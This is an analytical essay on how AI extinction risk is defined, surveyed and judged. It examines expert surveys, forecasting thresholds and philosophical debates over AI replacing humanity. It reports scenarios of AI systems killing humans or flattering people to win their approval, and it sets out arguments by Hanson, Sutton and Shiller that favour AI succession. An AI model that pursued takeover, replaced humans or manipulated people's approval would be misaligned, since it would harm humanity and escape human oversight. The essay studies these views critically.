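*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the simplest threshold, defining extinction in the strict biological sense as the point at which no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. It distinguishes this from the loss of a population able to reproduce, and from the collapse of civilisation, which scattered groups of people might survive. Under this definition, humanity would not yet be extinct while twenty elderly people survived on an island, even if its extinction had become certain.

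Forecasters often use higher thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions and checks their accuracy, ran a tournament in 2022 that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being alive and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked again in the spring of 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's people, or about 820 million.

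"Catastrophic" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts that gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts thought that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if people kept handling AI in much the same way. COVID-19 passed the threshold for deaths, and Hurricane Katrina passed the one for losses. If a newspaper described both surveys as being about "AI catastrophe", it would be combining figures for events whose death tolls could differ by a factor of 800.

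The main advantage of a threshold is that people can score the forecasts. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2035 and another gives 10%. If it doesn't happen, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.01. Even a good forecaster will sometimes be surprised, so a record of many forecasts is more informative than a single result.

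Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI and existential risk, and think that the futures in this literature can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. This seems right about most claims that humanity will lose its potential, but too strong for a claim with a date and a number. A forecast that humanity will die out in 2035 would be disproven if eight billion people were alive in 2036. No human could confirm a correct forecast of extinction, but if the threshold were the death of 10% of humanity, survivors could check the forecast.

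Thresholds can also miss what people care about most. The table compares FRI's two thresholds from 2022 with an expected-value definition.

| What happens | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 10% killed within five years | Large fraction of expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills half of humanity, and the survivors recover within a century | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A permanent dictatorship takes over without killing anyone | No | No | Yes, if life under it is bad enough |
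| Everyone freely decides not to have children | Yes, eventually | No | Depends on whether the absence of future people is a loss |
| AI systems slowly replace humans, who die of old age | Yes, eventually | No | Depends on the value of the AI systems' existence |

The dictatorship could permanently take away eight billion people's freedom without crossing either threshold. One could add a threshold for freedom, such as the share of adults who can vote in a contested election, but people would disagree about whether that was the right measure.

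The number of survivors also depends on who counts as a person. Suppose that parents edit their children's genes for many generations, until their descendants can no longer have children with unmodified humans. If only *Homo sapiens* counts, the number of people might fall below 5,000 even though the total population, including the modified descendants, was as large as ever. Some observers would call these descendants human and others would not, much as zoologists disagree about whether the northern white rhinoceros is a species. To avoid this dispute, a forecaster would have to specify in her question who counts as a person.

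### What surveys of AI researchers ask

The best-known figures on extinction come from questions that also cover other outcomes. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), respondents to one question estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

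If a survey question asks for the combined chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the answer doesn't show which outcome the respondent thinks is more likely. A researcher who sees a 9% chance that humans will survive but be permanently disempowered, and a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, will answer 10%. So will a researcher who reverses the two figures. The question also leaves "disempowerment" undefined. One respondent might consider humans disempowered if AI systems ran the economy and governments well but nobody could vote them out, while another might not consider this as severe as extinction.

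Other respondents in 2023 answered versions that added a time limit or a cause:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is surprising because the median probability for extinction from losing control of AI was twice that for extinction from AI advances in general. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, which also includes cases such as people using AI to design a deadly virus. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

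AI Impacts had also asked researchers to divide 100% probability among five possible effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. How respondents classify an outcome on this scale depends on their values. A researcher who expected happy AI systems to replace humanity, and who approved, could count that outcome as "extremely good", but would have to count it as extinction if asked about extinction directly. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues summarise the 2023 results in evaluative terms, reporting that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes "as bad as human extinction".

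AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all its questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022. Keeping the wording fixed makes the years easier to compare but also preserves any ambiguity. The next survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the median for the general question had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People often answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion could have doubled the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

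About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted responded, and the survey probably underrepresents those at leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues it drew on. The survey also shows how much wording can matter. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they did not give the same chance to automating every occupation being possible until 2098. Most people would expect these two dates to be close together. The 56-year gap is a reason not to read too much into a difference of five percentage points between two questions about extinction.

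Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the AI Impacts question. A survey can instead let researchers name their own concerns. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them about AI. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment and still worry more about misinformation if she thinks it is nearly certain.

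The same percentage can also refer to different events. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. This is much more pessimistic than the survey's median, because it excludes disempowerment and has a deadline. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him accurately, but a summary above the article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would bring the deadline forward by several years.

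*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than for human experts. The models may have agreed partly because they were trained on the same published estimates. We also can't tell from their agreement how much of the 10% was for extinction.

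Public polls can be even vaguer. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely it was that AI would "destroy humanity", and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely. The blog's title treats this as a fear of extinction. Some respondents may have meant that, but others may have imagined people surviving but losing their jobs, their freedom or their sense of purpose. A follow-up question about whether anyone would still be alive would have separated the two groups.

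## Comparing futures in which AI systems replace humans

Asking whether any humans would still be alive can't distinguish between futures in which AI systems remain and biological humans don't. Writers who agree that no humans are alive in such a future may still describe it differently, whether as human extinction, as AI succession, or as AI systems inheriting the Earth from their makers.

### Conquerors and descendants

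The physicist Max Tegmark describes two futures in which AI replaces humans in his book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In "conquerors", AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. In "descendants", AI systems give humans a "graceful exit", and people come to see the systems as worthy descendants, much as parents are proud of a child who is cleverer than they are.

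| | Conquerors | Descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans at the end | 0 | 0 |
| How humans disappear | AI gets rid of them | Gracefully, by a method the summary leaves open |
| What people think of the AI systems | Left open | They are proud of them |
| Whether the AI systems are conscious | Left open | Left open |

A surveyor could check several of the differences by counting early deaths, finding out whether people had agreed to the change, and recording what they thought of the AI systems. "Worthy" is an evaluation, but the summary attributes that judgment to the people in the story, so it can be accurate even if the systems are not worthy. The scenarios' names are more likely to sway a reader. "Conquerors" conveys the fact that the AI systems used force, but it also sounds like a criticism. "Descendants" suggests a family tie, and most people want their descendants to do well.

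Calling the AI systems that replace humans "conquerors" or "descendants" doesn't describe what happens after the last human dies. Systems called conquerors might lead long and happy lives, while those called descendants might feel nothing, even if the last people were proud of them.

People's pride is also weak evidence that things went well, because in Conn's summary the AI systems cause it. They might do so by behaving admirably or by flattering everyone for thirty years. The same problem arose with the water company that persuaded villagers to stop caring about their graves. A fairly neutral account would therefore include the cause of the pride: "People stopped having children, the last of them died of old age, and most approved of the AI systems, which had spent thirty years seeking their approval."

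### Whether AI systems would be our descendants

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson wants people to free their artificial descendants to choose what they will become. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a critical blog post, quotes his main point that human-level AI systems will be "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens. Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts to help one's descendants, even very different ones. He concludes that an instinct to fight AI systems because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

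A biologist would probably object to "literally". A woman's grandchild inherits about a quarter of her genes, but an AI system inherits none. A gene that led people to leave their land to AI systems instead of their grandchildren would soon become rare. Hanson could reply that AI systems inherit language, knowledge and habits of thought, as a pupil does from a teacher. This is partly true of language models, which learn from human writing, but it is a different kind of descent. Even if natural selection did favour helping AI systems, it wouldn't follow that people ought to help them, by Hume's Law.

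Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as part of humanity and celebrate their achievements, or as something else and be horrified. Patel answered that calling them part of humanity wouldn't settle how to feel about them, since the Nazis were human and few people would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. This seems right, and it suggests that a writer gains little by establishing that AI systems are or aren't humanity's "descendants".

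Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

The last step is open to doubt, since the cleverest humans often have little power. But even if the argument is sound, it shows only that succession will happen. Sutton accepts that it could go well or badly, and he wants any change to be voluntary. He is more enthusiastic in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, where he writes that one can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and that people should then embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". "Step" can suggest progress, so a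 writer who wanted readers to judge for themselves might prefer "change".

Hanson suspects that people who fear AI systems are prejudiced against them. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, and therefore that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. Carlsmith points out that this argument depends on whether the beliefs are false. Someone could predict that AI systems are more likely to murder everyone without any view about the value of AI systems, but predicting an almost worthless future also requires a standard of worth.

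### The case for stepping aside

A person who defends replacement need not avoid the word "extinction". Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people may one day have good reason to "engineer the extinction of the human race". His argument is roughly:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
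2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live much better lives than humans do.
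5. So people should let humanity die out and leave its resources to artificial creatures.

To support the third step, Shiller points to the common belief that it would be wrong to make the future much worse for a small benefit now. Most people think this about global warming, even though a different climate policy would lead to different people being born. He sees no good reason to accept a duty not to make the future worse while rejecting a duty to make it better.

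His proposal doesn't involve killing or forcing anyone, and he would not bar anyone from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether replacement is an obligation or only "the good and decent thing" to do.

Some people think human imperfections make life deeper. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whichever imperfections are worth having, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans already had the best mixture. Others value humanity for the variety it adds to the world. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be even more varied, and that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

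The argument works only if people now alive would lose little. If Scheffler is right that much of what people do would lose its point without later generations, they could lose a lot. Danaher offers a possible answer in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He thinks that our lives can be more meaningful if human-like lives continue after them, and that artificial beings could provide such a "collective afterlife". This might comfort a novelist who hopes for readers, but it would do less for a cancer researcher, since artificial successors can't get cancer.

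Shiller also asks what is both valuable and irreplaceable about humans, and suggests naturalness as the obvious candidate. Someone who shares Cohen's bias towards existing things could answer that she values humanity itself, not a feature that artificial creatures would lack. Shiller accepts that readers may treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that people could ever know whether they had created an artificial mind.

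### The case that nothing of value would remain

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares agree with some of this. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like their own. They think humanity should eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But they expect that a superintelligence built on the present course would kill everyone and produce a future that is horrifying even by "broad cosmopolitan" standards, which allow for strange and alien civilisations.

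One reason is that most possible minds don't share those standards. A superintelligence that cared nothing for other minds would probably take the resources that other civilisations needed. Another reason is that the superintelligence might not be conscious. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a feature of minds is likely to exist in the distant future mainly if something wants it to. A system that wanted as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would have no reason to want joy. It also might not need feelings to pursue its goal, just as the chess computer Deep Blue would not have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain.

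They are less certain about this than about the killing. If forced to make up a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower.

In the same answer about non-human values, Soares illustrates the danger with a parable in which an AI system burns the Earth for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex because no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching them. A surveyor who measured only the galaxies' complexity might report that they were flourishing.

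Shiller could agree that such a future is worthless, since he recommends replacement only by creatures with much better lives. Yudkowsky and Soares would like the galaxies to be full of beings who care about one another and have fun, whether or not they are human. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI systems would be like. The two sides might rank most futures the same way if they knew how the people in them had died and what the AI systems felt.

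But they might not agree about every future. Suppose AI systems filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares say this would probably be a tragedy compared with a more varied future. Someone who valued only pleasure might think it the best possible outcome. The two sides could agree on every fact about those brains, including what it was like to be one.

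Sutton's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares may also be about values. They quote him asking "is it so bad?" about a future in which AI systems take over and kill everyone. He thinks it is arrogant to assume that the human form should last forever. In the passage they quote, he doesn't say whether the AI systems would be conscious.

Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and has asked why it would be bad for a superintelligence to kill everyone. Almost everybody agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be bad. People's despair might also be worse than in other disasters, because they could not reassure each other that humanity would survive. Torres is inclined to think that only such harms would make extinction bad. On that view, extinction need not be bad at all if a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade people to stop having children and they did so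 freely.

Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of the happiness it would prevent. The philosopher David Benatar thinks a world without people would be better than one with them, but he would still object to killing them.

Torres also points out that on a broad definition of "humanity" like Bostrom's, a superintelligence that killed every person would count as humanity, so humanity would not be extinct. Two people who say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore want very different things.

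### Whose values the verdicts rely on

Even a broad cosmopolitan standard is somebody's standard. In an essay on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Carlsmith examines whether people today have any right to impose their values on the future. Lewis imagined a generation that gains complete control over human nature, letting a few hundred "conditioners" decide what billions of later people will value. In his comparison, a teacher who passes on a morality that she must also follow is like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. The conditioners, who recognise no such morality, are like poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

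Carlsmith thinks people who learned to control the values of advanced AI systems could be in much the same position as the conditioners. A worldwide vote would not entirely solve the problem, because the voters would be a tiny fraction of everyone who had to live with the result.

What it means to call a future worthless depends partly on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. If there are, "That future is worthless" could be a true report, and AI systems that disagreed would be mistaken. Carlsmith leans against realism but takes it seriously enough to want people to be able to notice if it is true. If realism is false, the sentence seems to mean only that the future is worthless by certain standards, such as the speaker's. AI systems that loved titanium cubes would have other standards, and there might be no fact that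 showed them to be wrong.

Refusing to choose the AI systems' values would not be neutral. Carlsmith points out that, on Yudkowsky's view, AI systems built carelessly, for profit or out of curiosity, would kill everyone. A developer who left the systems' values to chance would still be responsible for taking that risk.

People who describe the future can also take their own values for granted. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher observes that studies of technological risk often predict enormous changes in technology but little change in what people value. He recommends exploring possible future values systematically. People find it hard to imagine moral outlooks they reject, but he thinks this is a smaller problem for describing an outlook than for endorsing it. A historian who doesn't believe that the Sun goes round the Earth can still explain what it was like to believe it. Someone comparing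 futures could likewise report what the AI systems value and what people today would think of those values, and say who holds each view.

### Uploading by destructive brain scanning

A whole-brain emulation is a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain to a chosen level of detail. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think detailed emulations of human brains may be decades away, if possible at all. One proposed method is to preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan each one, which destroys the brain.

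Suppose a woman called Ruth has this done, and a program then starts that remembers her childhood and recognises her husband. Her sister says Ruth has died, while her husband says Ruth now lives on a computer. They agree about what happened to her brain and what the program can remember.

The sister and the husband may disagree about what a person is rather than about values. She may think that a person is a living body, and he may think that a person continues wherever their memories and character do. Each might wish the other were right. But the husband's view has a problem if a scanner leaves the brain intact. Ruth would then wake up next to a program with the same memories, and, as with Hobbes's two ships, they can't both be the original. He could say that the program is Ruth only if her brain no longer works, but then whether she is on the computer would depend on what happened to a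 brain in another room.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of brain emulations. Hanson wanted to avoid the philosophy of mind, but the economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson tacitly assumed emulations are as human as anyone else. Caplan's evidence was that the book says very little about biological humans in that age. If Caplan is right, Hanson took a philosophical position by choosing which facts to include.

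In a discussion on Econlib (2016), Hanson told a critic that such horror makes sense only to someone who thinks a creature's moral value depends on which atoms it is made of. This would be unfair to Ruth's sister, who could believe that the program is conscious and as valuable as any human, and still believe that Ruth is dead. Hanson also denied being indifferent to such losses. He said that lowering the total value of the future from 5.0 to 4.9 could be a huge harm, because the total might be huge.

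Another participant in the Econlib discussion doubted that people could go extinct once emulations existed, because anyone who could scan a brain could presumably also assemble a human genome, make synthetic egg and sperm cells, and bring humans back. The species would still have been extinct under the IUCN's definition from the moment its last member died, though it might hardly have been lost if loss is measured by reachability.

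### Deleting and retiring AI models

Bradley and Saad use emulations to ask whether making AI systems safe could wrong them. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind creates an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma doesn't continue the life of any one volunteer, so nobody has been uploaded. Engineers repeatedly test and alter her, and routinely delete whole copies of her.

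Bradley and Saad argue that many of these copies were distinct persons, and that destroying a person is usually seriously wrong. OpenMind might plead self-defence, but the early copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and the company had created the later ones knowing that they could be dangerous. Its best defence may be that it had treated the copies so badly that destroying them was kinder than letting them continue. But this would hardly answer the separate charge that it had made them suffer.

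It is harder to say what would count as destroying a language model. Developers store a model as a large set of numbers, called weights, and can run many copies from them. When a developer retires a model, customers lose access to it but the weights may remain. In that case the model still exists if it is its weights, but if it is the activity of running them, it has stopped until the developer starts it again. Deleting one of a thousand running copies would leave the weights untouched, but if that copy had spent a year accumulating its own memories, nobody could recover them from the weights.

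In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. "Preserve" is fairly neutral here, because even someone who is sure that models feel nothing can check whether Anthropic has kept the weights. But keeping the weights would not meet Bradley and Saad's objection if each copy, with its own memories, were a separate person.

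### Two invented futures

The following two invented futures each start with eight billion people and end 150 years later. In Future A, everyone lives out a normal life, but people have so few children that only ten million humans remain at the end. They live in a protected region, and AI systems use the rest of the Earth. In Future B, people have no more children, and everyone agrees to a destructive brain scan at age 60, or immediately if they are older. To keep the numbers simple, nobody dies before being scanned.

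| After 150 years | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 10 million | 0 |
| Minds that each come from one person's scan | 0 | 8 billion |
| Minds blended from several people's scans | 0 | 2 billion |
| People killed against their will | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the AI systems or scanned minds are conscious | Unknown | Unknown |

Whether humanity has survived depends on what has to continue.

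| What has to continue | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | Survives | Does not survive |
| The memories and character of people alive at the start | Does not survive | Survives |
| A purpose, if it is raising children | Survives | Does not survive |
| A purpose, if it is gaining knowledge | Survives, on a small scale | Survives |

The second row is about individual minds. If psychological continuity also includes parents teaching their children languages and songs, humanity survives in A too. The last two rows differ because humanity, like the village, has no founding charter that states its purpose.

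None of this shows which future is better, because ranking them also requires a view about what matters. Someone who thinks humanity survives only in A might still prefer B, as Shiller probably would if the minds in B had much better lives.

Suppose she wants to maximise welfare, and looks mainly at the years after the 150 are over because there could be so many of them. If each human in A has a welfare of *a* per year and each mind in B has a welfare of *b*, B is better when

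*10 billion × b > 10 million × a*

This is true whenever *b* is more than a thousandth of *a*. But the formula leaves out the AI systems in A. If there were a trillion of them and they were happy, A could easily be better. The maximiser needs to know which minds are conscious, though she doesn't need to know whether Ruth's husband is right about uploading.

Someone who gives priority to people now alive faces the opposite situation. A woman who is 30 at the start might live to 80 in A, another 50 years. In B, she lives 30 more years before her scan, and then a program with her memories runs for the remaining 120. B therefore gives her 150 years if the program is her, but only 30 if it is not.

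A third reader wants to conserve what exists. If people survive scanning, she has to choose between preserving the human species, which happens only in A, and preserving the individual people, which happens only in B. If scanning kills them, A is clearly better by her standard.

The next table assumes that the scanned minds in B are conscious and live well, and that the AI systems in A feel nothing.

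| What matters | If people survive scanning | If scanning kills them |
|---|---|---|
| Conserving what exists | Depends on whether species or individuals matter more | A |
| Maximising welfare | B | B |
| Priority to people now alive | B | A |

The survival criterion reverses the ranking for the reader who prioritises people now alive, but not for the maximiser. If all three readers agree that scanning kills people, their values alone lead them to different rankings.

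Other rankings are the same on all three views. If the minds in B feel nothing and the ten million humans in A live well, A is better, provided that a program without experiences can't be a surviving person. A is also better than a violent version of itself, in which AI systems kill most people in the first week and keep enough alive for a population of ten million 150 years later. The maximiser would count the terror and the lost years against the violent version, and the other two readers would count the deaths. But a table that recorded only who was alive at the end would be the same for both versions.
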